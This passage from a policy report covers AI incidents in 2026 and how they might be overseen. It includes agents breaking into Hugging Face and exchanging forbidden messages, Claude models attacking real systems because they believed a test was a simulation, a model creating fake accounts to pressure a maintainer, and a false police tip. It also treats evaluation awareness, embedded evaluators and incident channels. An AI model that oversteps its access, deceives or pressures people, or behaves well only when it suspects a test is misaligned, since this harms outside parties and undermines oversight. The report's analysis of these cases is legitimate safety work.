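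The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows that outsiders can learn a lot in a few days but still miss things. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the two originally planned. OpenAI at first provided about 285 records of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. The investigators estimate that their final data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

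The investigators could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had responded. The records were so long that the investigators relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them.

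Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls in drafting the report, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

### Anthropic's incidents and the false police tip

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, so an alarm on traffic leaving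 the test environment would probably have caught the intrusions as they happened.

Anthropic has since cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Another new system blocks a model that appears to be attacking its test environment and alerts a person (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Outsiders learned of the four cases in stages over almost six weeks, and only Anthropic could judge whether the list was complete at any point.

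In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that during one of its own tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The first public reports of the incident appeared the same month. The institute had its own records of the test, so it did not depend on the developer to come forward.

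A much smaller incident took longer to surface. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

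The police had the tip but had marked it as spam, and they had no sign that an AI company was responsible. A review of everything the model sent to live websites could have found it within a day. The police could have caught it as quickly if automated messages carried the developer's name and an address for complaints. The tip came from Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so monitoring should not be limited to the newest models.

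The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard companies look for them. Nolan reports in the article on the firings that OpenAI spent months reviewing its agents' past activity, and by the start of October had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned behaviour affecting them. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A log that victims could add to would be more useful still, because Hugging Face knew about its intrusion before OpenAI did but didn't know whose agents were responsible.

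### Company risk reports

A risk report is a developer's own assessment of what its models could do and how well its safeguards would hold. The people who write it have the best access of anyone, because they can read internal logs and question colleagues. But a bad finding would delay their employer's plans, and they may share the assumptions of the people they are assessing.

Outside reviewers can correct some of this, depending on the terms they work under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers cannot tell how many other reviews went unpublished.

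METR had better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information METR could disclose. The assessment covers companies rather than particular models, and METR intends to repeat it periodically instead of waiting for product launches. Periodic assessments could detect a dangerous research prototype that a company never plans to sell.

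### Government tests and models that suspect a test

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies' profits, and some of their staff can use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks. But the UK institute needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. Outside testers often work under tight limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, so they soon reach its usage cap and can't complete large evaluations before launch.

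Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, would remain a problem even with more access. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. The UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its developers' intentions.

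In the worst case, such suspicion could hide almost all misconduct. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, testers will see misconduct in only 0.4% of all tests, and 200 tests would have a 45% chance of finding none. The institute's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would.

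*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute looked into this question after its July incident. The institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, so its belief that nothing was real can't have been the main reason for the attack. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful, so asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict its actions. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it hard to know how much safer they are.

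Evaluation awareness can also cause harm directly. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models wrongly thought they were in a simulation and acted on real systems as though nothing were at stake. More realistic tests may help, though a capable model can probably keep finding differences between tests and real use. Models' behavior in ordinary work inside the company is better evidence, but only people with access to the company's records can examine it.

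### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to admitting a team of them as the first step in a wider plan to slow AI progress. The evaluators would check that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models.

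ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan to give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. According to Nolan's September report on the plan, evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

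Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving access to a METR team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

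Redaction has already limited what the public can learn from this kind of access. METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research was heavily redacted, although METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what that evidence shows.

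OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give each the access its assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's tests may have missed.

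In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. If access ends after four months and covers only chosen subjects, a company can postpone an awkward project until the access ends or leave it off the list of subjects. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside evaluators or auditors.

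The terms of Apollo's pilot, which Mowshowitz quotes, protect some unwelcome findings. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

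Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedding evaluators, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. A bank can't legally turn these supervisors away, and regulators can order it to change its conduct. Even these powers may not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings outstanding, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix known problems quickly.

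AI evaluators have no comparable powers. The companies invite them, agree on the scope with them and can decline to renew the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. To address the first problem, Amodei proposes that governments require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment.

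Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. This is a good case for keeping some evidence from the public, but a weaker one for letting the company choose what to withhold. A government office with security clearance could read the full version and rule on disputed redactions.

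Even with better access, evaluators also need methods for interpreting what they find. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. Researchers need to see the evidence to develop such methods, and they can't see it if a few evaluators judge it privately.

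Apollo's approach addresses part of this objection by starting from specific claims, such as that a model has not attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator can look for counterexamples to such a claim even without an agreed measure of overall risk, though finding none is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

Evaluators also become targets for thieves and spies, especially if they hold secrets from several rival companies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that others probed its systems in May and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. When Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on METR, a danger that METR misses could go unnoticed at both companies. Adding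 more evaluators would reduce that risk but give more people access to the secrets.

### What the law requires companies to report

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
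| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under a voluntary code of practice |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office keeps incident reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. A violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, a small sum for the largest companies.

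The legal definition of an incident leaves out many useful warnings. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies, and the false police tip almost certainly does not. The EU's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so it is unclear how far they apply to a research prototype that was never for sale.

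Even a broader definition would not have exposed the Hugging Face attack earlier. California's deadline starts at discovery, and OpenAI made its involvement public two days after its security alert. The damaging delay came earlier, when the company had the evidence but nobody responsible had understood it. A law could address this by requiring developers to monitor all internal use of their most capable models and to report any large gap in that monitoring.

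Officials can also demand evidence after an incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the start of October, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials can use such powers to get documents that a company would not volunteer, but they need to know enough to ask for them.

The laws' own sponsors don't expect them to be sufficient. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called the summer's incidents a warning shot. Its signatories include the lead lawmakers behind the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois. They expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, and they asked companies to agree immediately on a way to pace development that third parties can verify.

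### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a danger that doesn't appear in any log, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. This protection does little for an engineer in another department who sees something alarming. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

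Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, explains that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or use internal channels, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thinks disclosures to outside AI safety groups probably shouldn't be protected.

This gap became important when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. OpenAI accused them of violating its rules on sensitive information. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. Korbak, the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, says he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Wang, accused of opening an executive's email, says the access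 dated from earlier work and the IT department had failed to remove it.

OpenAI denies firing people for raising concerns and says that all three broke its policies more than once. Too little of the evidence is public to settle the dispute. The three warn that the firings are discouraging their former colleagues from speaking up. That would be a problem whoever is right, because embedded evaluators depend on those colleagues to tell them where to look.

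Legislators could protect disclosures to evaluators without protecting public leaks. An employee could share relevant information with any evaluator the company has admitted, and the company could not punish the employee for doing so. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential. Under such a rule, an employee who noticed agents exchanging forbidden messages in late May could have told an evaluator the same day.

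## Judging a warning and deciding in time

If an employee tells an evaluator that agents are exchanging forbidden messages, someone has to decide whether the messages matter, who else should know, and whether to stop the work. At OpenAI in May 2026, this process failed almost at once because a team noticed the messages but nobody with the power to act understood them.

### From first report to decision

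The developer's security staff, who hold the logs and are on duty at night, will usually do the triage, the quick sorting of reports by urgency. Within hours, they need to establish whether the event happened, is still going on and reaches beyond the company. They also need to save the records. Triage can be fast once somebody starts it. After a security alert in July pointed OpenAI's staff to the agents, they took a day to connect the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. But a developer's staff could dismiss an embarrassing report. To prevent this, the company's software could copy every report above a set severity to an outside assessor.

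Embedded evaluators are the natural choice for the independent assessment because they already know the company's systems. A government AI security institute could also do it. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, CAISI is the government's main point of contact with frontier developers and has agreements to test the major American companies' models before release. CAISI and its British counterpart have the expertise, but they rely heavily on developers' cooperation, and a testing agreement doesn't give an institute the power to stop a project.

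Other developers need to hear about an incident early because their models may have the same weakness. Governments need to hear because they may see the effects without knowing the cause. The first notice can be short, covering what happened and when, what kind of system was involved, whether the event is still going on, and whom to call. If the sender waits for a full explanation, everyone else will start taking precautions late. Full technical details could also help an attacker repeat the incident.

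Someone with legal authority, usually a government, has to make the decision. A national task force could bring together the relevant officials, who in Washington are spread across the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). But it would have little technical evidence of its own and might not be impartial. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A task force that answers to a president with that view will find it hard to stop the country's leading company.

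An international scientific panel would depend less on any one country's lead. The United Nations created one in 2025, with 40 experts who report annually. It has no right to see a company's records, and an annual report is no use in an emergency. Such a panel could do more by helping to define a serious incident in advance and reviewing afterwards whether the assessors were right.

### Why most confirmed alerts may be false

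When real dangers are rare, most of the alerts confirmed by even a good assessment can be false. If 1% of alerts are real, and the assessment confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, then out of 1,000 alerts it would confirm 9 of the 10 real ones and about 50 of the 990 false ones. Only 9 of the roughly 59 confirmed alerts, or about 15%, would be real.

A second check of the same quality would raise this from 15% to about 77% if its errors were independent of the first check's. If the second assessor reads the first one's report and repeats the same test, the figure may barely rise. The second assessor should therefore start from the raw records. However, the two checks together miss about 2 of the 10 real dangers, compared with 1 for a single check, so staff should keep records of dismissed alerts and look for patterns in them.

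These rates are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the first, the share of alerts that are real. If that share were 10%, an alert confirmed by a single check would be 67% likely to be real. A company can't know its own share unless it logs its alerts and how each one turned out.

A response is worth making if it costs less than the damage it would prevent multiplied by the chance that the alert is real. For example, if acting on a real alert would prevent $10 billion of damage, the response is worth making if it costs less than $10 billion multiplied by that chance.

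| Evidence so far | Chance that the alert is real | Most that a response is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, not yet checked | 1% | $100 million |
| Confirmed by one check | 15% | $1.5 billion |
| Confirmed by two independent checks | 77% | $7.7 billion |

The first responses to a warning should be inexpensive and easy to reverse. A developer can cut an agent's internet access, or save the state of a training run and pause it for a few days, and lose little if the alarm was false. Withdrawing a model that hospitals depend on, stopping a company's research for months, or publicly accusing another state should wait for stronger evidence. Starting with inexpensive responses also keeps people willing to report, because an engineer who expects every alarm to cost the company a lot of money will hesitate to raise one.

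A 15% chance of millions of deaths is enough to justify a very expensive response, even before a second check is finished. It would still make sense to start with reversible steps, as long as they contain the danger until the check is done.

### The time budget

Models keep improving while people check and deliberate. If a capability measure doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, if an institution takes two months to detect a danger and three to deliberate, the measure grows 2.6-fold before anyone acts, for example from a time horizon of 27 hours to about 71 hours.

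Both delays are plausible. At OpenAI, nearly two months passed between the first sighting of the agents' messages and the alert that led staff to them. Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold about three months after its August report on the pace of its research, although it also gained evidence in that time.

| Time to detect | Time to deliberate | Growth before anyone acts |
|---|---|---|
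| 2 months | 3 months | 2.6-fold |
| 2 months | 2 weeks | 1.6-fold |
| 2 weeks | 3 months | 1.9-fold |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1.2-fold |

The 2.6-fold growth in time horizon matters because the developer may have replaced the model that the assessors' evidence describes by the time they finish. The newer model isn't necessarily 2.6 times as dangerous. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the time horizon would grow almost sevenfold in the same five months.

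Designers can also set a deadline by deciding how much growth they will accept. At the current rate, keeping growth below 50% means taking no more than about nine weeks from first sign to action. Temporarily pausing the project in question allows more time, because its models stop improving while the assessors work, but other developers carry on unless they pause too.

Other dangers move too fast for any of this. AsiaOne's September article describes proposals by American and Chinese experts, who think that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. In such cases, all the deliberation has to happen beforehand.

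### Standing authority and responses agreed in advance

Standing authority is power that a named official or body already holds when a warning arrives. Without it, people spend the first weeks of an emergency arguing about who may give orders. The holder needs a deputy, a deadline for deciding, and secure access to the evidence. It also helps to settle in advance what happens if the holder misses the deadline, since delay otherwise favours whoever wants to continue.

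Agreeing on responses in advance saves still more time. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on early warning signs and a response to each. The proposed signs include an unusual jump in a developer's use of chips and a development practice that makes it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing. When the signs show a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified development steps would slow down or stop before anyone reaches it. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit.

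National law could work the same way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A statute setting such limits could name the official who applies them and give that official a fixed number of days to act.

Given the base rates above, an automatic rule that shut down a company for six months after every confirmed alert would be wrong about 85% of the time. Automatic responses should therefore be limited to steps that cause little disruption, and people should decide on the more disruptive ones. A workable timetable might allow one day for triage, ten for an independent assessment and three for a decision, with the riskiest activity on hold throughout.

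### How many parties should have to agree

Joint authorisation is a rule that a dangerous step needs the consent of several independent parties. It is the most direct answer to the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, each of five actors had a 16% chance of wrongly approving a harmful step, and at least one went ahead 58% of the time. If at least three of the five have to agree, the chance that the step goes ahead is:

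Σ C(5, *k*) × 0.16^*k* × 0.84^(5−*k*), summed over *k* = 3, 4 and 5

This comes to about 3%. Stricter rules block even more harmful steps, but they also block more good ones. The table assumes that a good step is as far above zero as the harmful one is below it, so each party also has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting the good step.

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a good step |
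|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

The best voting rule depends on how much worse it is to approve a harmful proposal than to block a good one. If harmful and good proposals are equally common, a simple majority is best when wrongly approving is up to about 5 times as bad as wrongly blocking. If it is between about 5 and 150 times as bad, requiring four approvals is better. Unanimity is best only above that, so it suits a few irreversible steps, such as releasing the weights of a model that could help people make a pandemic virus.

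These figures assume that the five parties judge independently. If half the variance of their errors is shared, a majority approves the harmful step about 11% of the time instead of 3%. If they all rely on the same estimate, the figure is 16% under every voting rule, so voting does not reduce the risk. A panel of five people who have read the same company briefing comes close to this.

Letting an interested party vote also weakens the rule. A developer that has asked to take a step will vote for it. If it holds one of the five votes, a three-of-five rule requires only two of the other four voters to agree, and the chance of approving a harmful step rises from 3% to 12%. The developer should present its case but not vote.

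### Who can block a step and who can call a halt

Veto power should belong to bodies that have seen the full evidence and don't profit from the result. For a training run that has crossed a tripwire, these might be the embedded evaluators, an AI security institute, the national authority responsible for public safety, and two assessors from separate organisations. The run would need approval from four of the five, so any two could block it by withholding consent. No single body could block it indefinitely, except where the law requires unanimous approval for irreversible steps. If the parties miss their deadline, the step doesn't go ahead.

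Many more people should have the power to call a halt. The first people to notice a danger may be security engineers who aren't on any panel, and they can't wait for a vote. Similarly, airlines commonly let either pilot call for the aircraft to abandon a landing, and the two discuss the reasons once it is climbing again.

Letting any one of five parties halt a project has the same fault as requiring all five to approve it, since either rule would stop a good project 58% of the time. The halt is acceptable because it ends, whereas the harm from a wrongly approved step may last indefinitely. If a halt lasts seven days unless a majority extends it, five parties would delay a good project by about four days on average, and ten parties would delay it by just under six.

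A seven-day limit on a halt creates two risks. A company could wait for the halt to expire, so the panel should have to hold a recorded vote on an extension before the time runs out. Someone could also call one halt after another, so a second halt on the same grounds should require new evidence or a second party's support.

### The US–China incident channel

When an AI incident crosses a border, the government on the other side also has to judge it, often with less information. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips. The two governments agreed to the idea later that week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

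The White House fact sheet on the visit announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese version uses "AI" but is otherwise almost identical (texts printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

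Neither text defines an incident. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for serious incidents and said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Lonergan notes that the arrangement includes no way to verify or enforce it. She compares it to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which made rivals less likely to misread each other but did not limit their weapons.

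If one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity, another country might mistake the response for an attack, but an explanation could still prevent a war. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the experts in AsiaOne's September article, wants a military hotline on which a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The explanation would be easier to believe if both sides already kept such operations under human control. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

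The model for all such links is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It carried text, which gave each side time to read and think. Technicians tested it every hour, and leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and several later crises. Miller (2021), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls hotlines "an insurance policy worth having" but warns that states can also misuse them or send threats over them. A government could misuse an AI channel too, for example by describing a deliberate cyberattack as a malfunction.

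China's record with American hotlines is worse. Freeman and McFarland (2026) recount in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2022, American defence leaders could not reach their counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and in 2023 Beijing refused a call after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. The exception came in autumn 2020, when General Mark Milley used the defence telephone link to assure his counterpart that Trump would not manufacture a crisis with China before the election. Unofficial contacts had helped by passing on Chinese concerns.

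Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations. Chinese leaders suspect that crisis links embolden the United States to take risks, and some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage. Lower-ranking officials also can't speak to a foreign government until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. In 2020, however, Beijing thought American military action might be imminent and wanted to know more. An AI channel might therefore work when China fears an attack and fail when an incident is merely embarrassing, though one success is weak evidence for either prediction.

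Some of these problems have practical remedies. Freeman and McFarland cite the risk expert Christian Ruhl, who argues for a text-based line on which an official can acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior officer in Beijing could then confirm within minutes that the warning had arrived, while the leadership decided how to reply. Elmgren and Koh say that setting up a call on the existing defence link takes 48 hours' notice.

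Elmgren and Koh would have civilian agencies run the channel, because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. The State Department could run the American end with CAISI's help, and the Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The State Department already hosts a centre that has exchanged arms-control messages with Moscow around the clock since 1988. Routine messages would keep the AI channel working between emergencies.

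The proposal defines an incident narrowly, as a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This would keep minor bugs off the line, but it would also exclude a steady acceleration in AI research, which may be more important for the other government to know about. Reports of clearly hostile acts by a state would also go through other channels. But in the first minutes of an incident, nobody may know whether it is a hostile act, so the rule should let a government send a warning before it knows the cause.

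A nuclear hotline also has an advantage over an AI channel because governments control their own missiles, while an AI incident may begin inside a company that hasn't noticed it or hasn't told anyone. California gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents, and a government can't warn another about an incident until it learns of it. Elmgren and Koh concede that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, but argue that waiting for it to mature would take too long.

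In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose supplementing the channel with regular meetings, modelled on a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures, and review each incident together. These reviews could also show how many alerts had been real, which both governments would need to know before deciding how strongly to react to the next alert.

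## Getting rival companies to hold back together

An official or panel that halts one company's project does not slow its competitors. In the earlier example, at least one of five developers took a harmful step 58% of the time. If one developer drops out and the other four carry on, the figure falls only to 50%. The cautious company may also lose customers, investors and staff to rivals that take more risks.

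### Why each company prefers to race

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily halting progress. Suppose companies A and B must each choose to pace or race. The numbers are the value of each outcome to each company, counting both profits and safety.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

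If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to pace and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

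Promises alone don't solve the problem, because a company that believes its rival's promise to pace can still gain by racing. A penalty can change the decision. Suppose inspectors catch a racing company with probability *q*, and it then suffers a penalty worth *F*. On average, racing is now worth 4 − *qF* if the rival paces and 1 − *qF* if the rival races. Pacing is the better choice in both cases if:

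3 > 4 − *qF* and 0 > 1 − *qF*

Both inequalities reduce to *qF* > 1, the deterrence condition. Cheating is unprofitable when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating, which is 1 in this game. If the penalty is 2, inspectors must have a better than 50% chance of catching a violation. If it is 5, any chance above 20% is enough. If it is less than 1, even certain detection does not deter cheating. California's maximum fine of $1 million could not deter a company that expected to gain more than that by racing.

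Inspectors may also penalise a pacing company by mistake. If they do so with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*F* > 1. With a penalty of 2, a 60% chance of catching a racing company and a 20% chance of wrongly penalising a pacing one, racing is again the better choice. Raising the penalty to 3 restores deterrence, but a pacing company then expects to lose 0.6 to wrongful penalties, which gives it a reason not to join the agreement.

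Companies can also punish one another for cheating by going back to racing. Suppose they receive the payoffs in the table every month, and one company's cheating ends the agreement for good as soon as the other finds out. If each company values next month's payoff at 90% of this month's, cheating benefits it only if the cheating stays hidden for at least 11 months. At 70%, four months are enough. A company that thinks a short lead could decide the race cares little about later months, so the threat of renewed racing will do little to restrain it.

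All of this assumes that a company's favourite outcome is racing alone. A company that fears its own systems might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then want to pace if its rival paced, and would do so even without a penalty for racing if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to pace. Such companies mainly need reliable information about each other. The leading developers' public statements in 2026 fit these preferences better, but a company that preferred to race alone would have good reason to make the same statements.

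### From conditional offers to a common demand

In June 2026, Anthropic said that it would slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The offer committed the company to little at the time, because nobody could verify a slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that month that its chief executive, Amodei, also wanted the state involved. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a wise but very slow tree.

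OpenAI shifted its position after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Axios' article on the prisoner's dilemma, Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, employees of several frontier developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing automated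 AI development, but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Amodei and Jared Kaplan signed for Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki and the head of safety, Saachi Jain, signed for OpenAI. Senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, found Elon Musk's company xAI conspicuously missing.

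In an early count by company that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The statement is good evidence of worry among senior researchers, but it doesn't show what most employees think. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen it.

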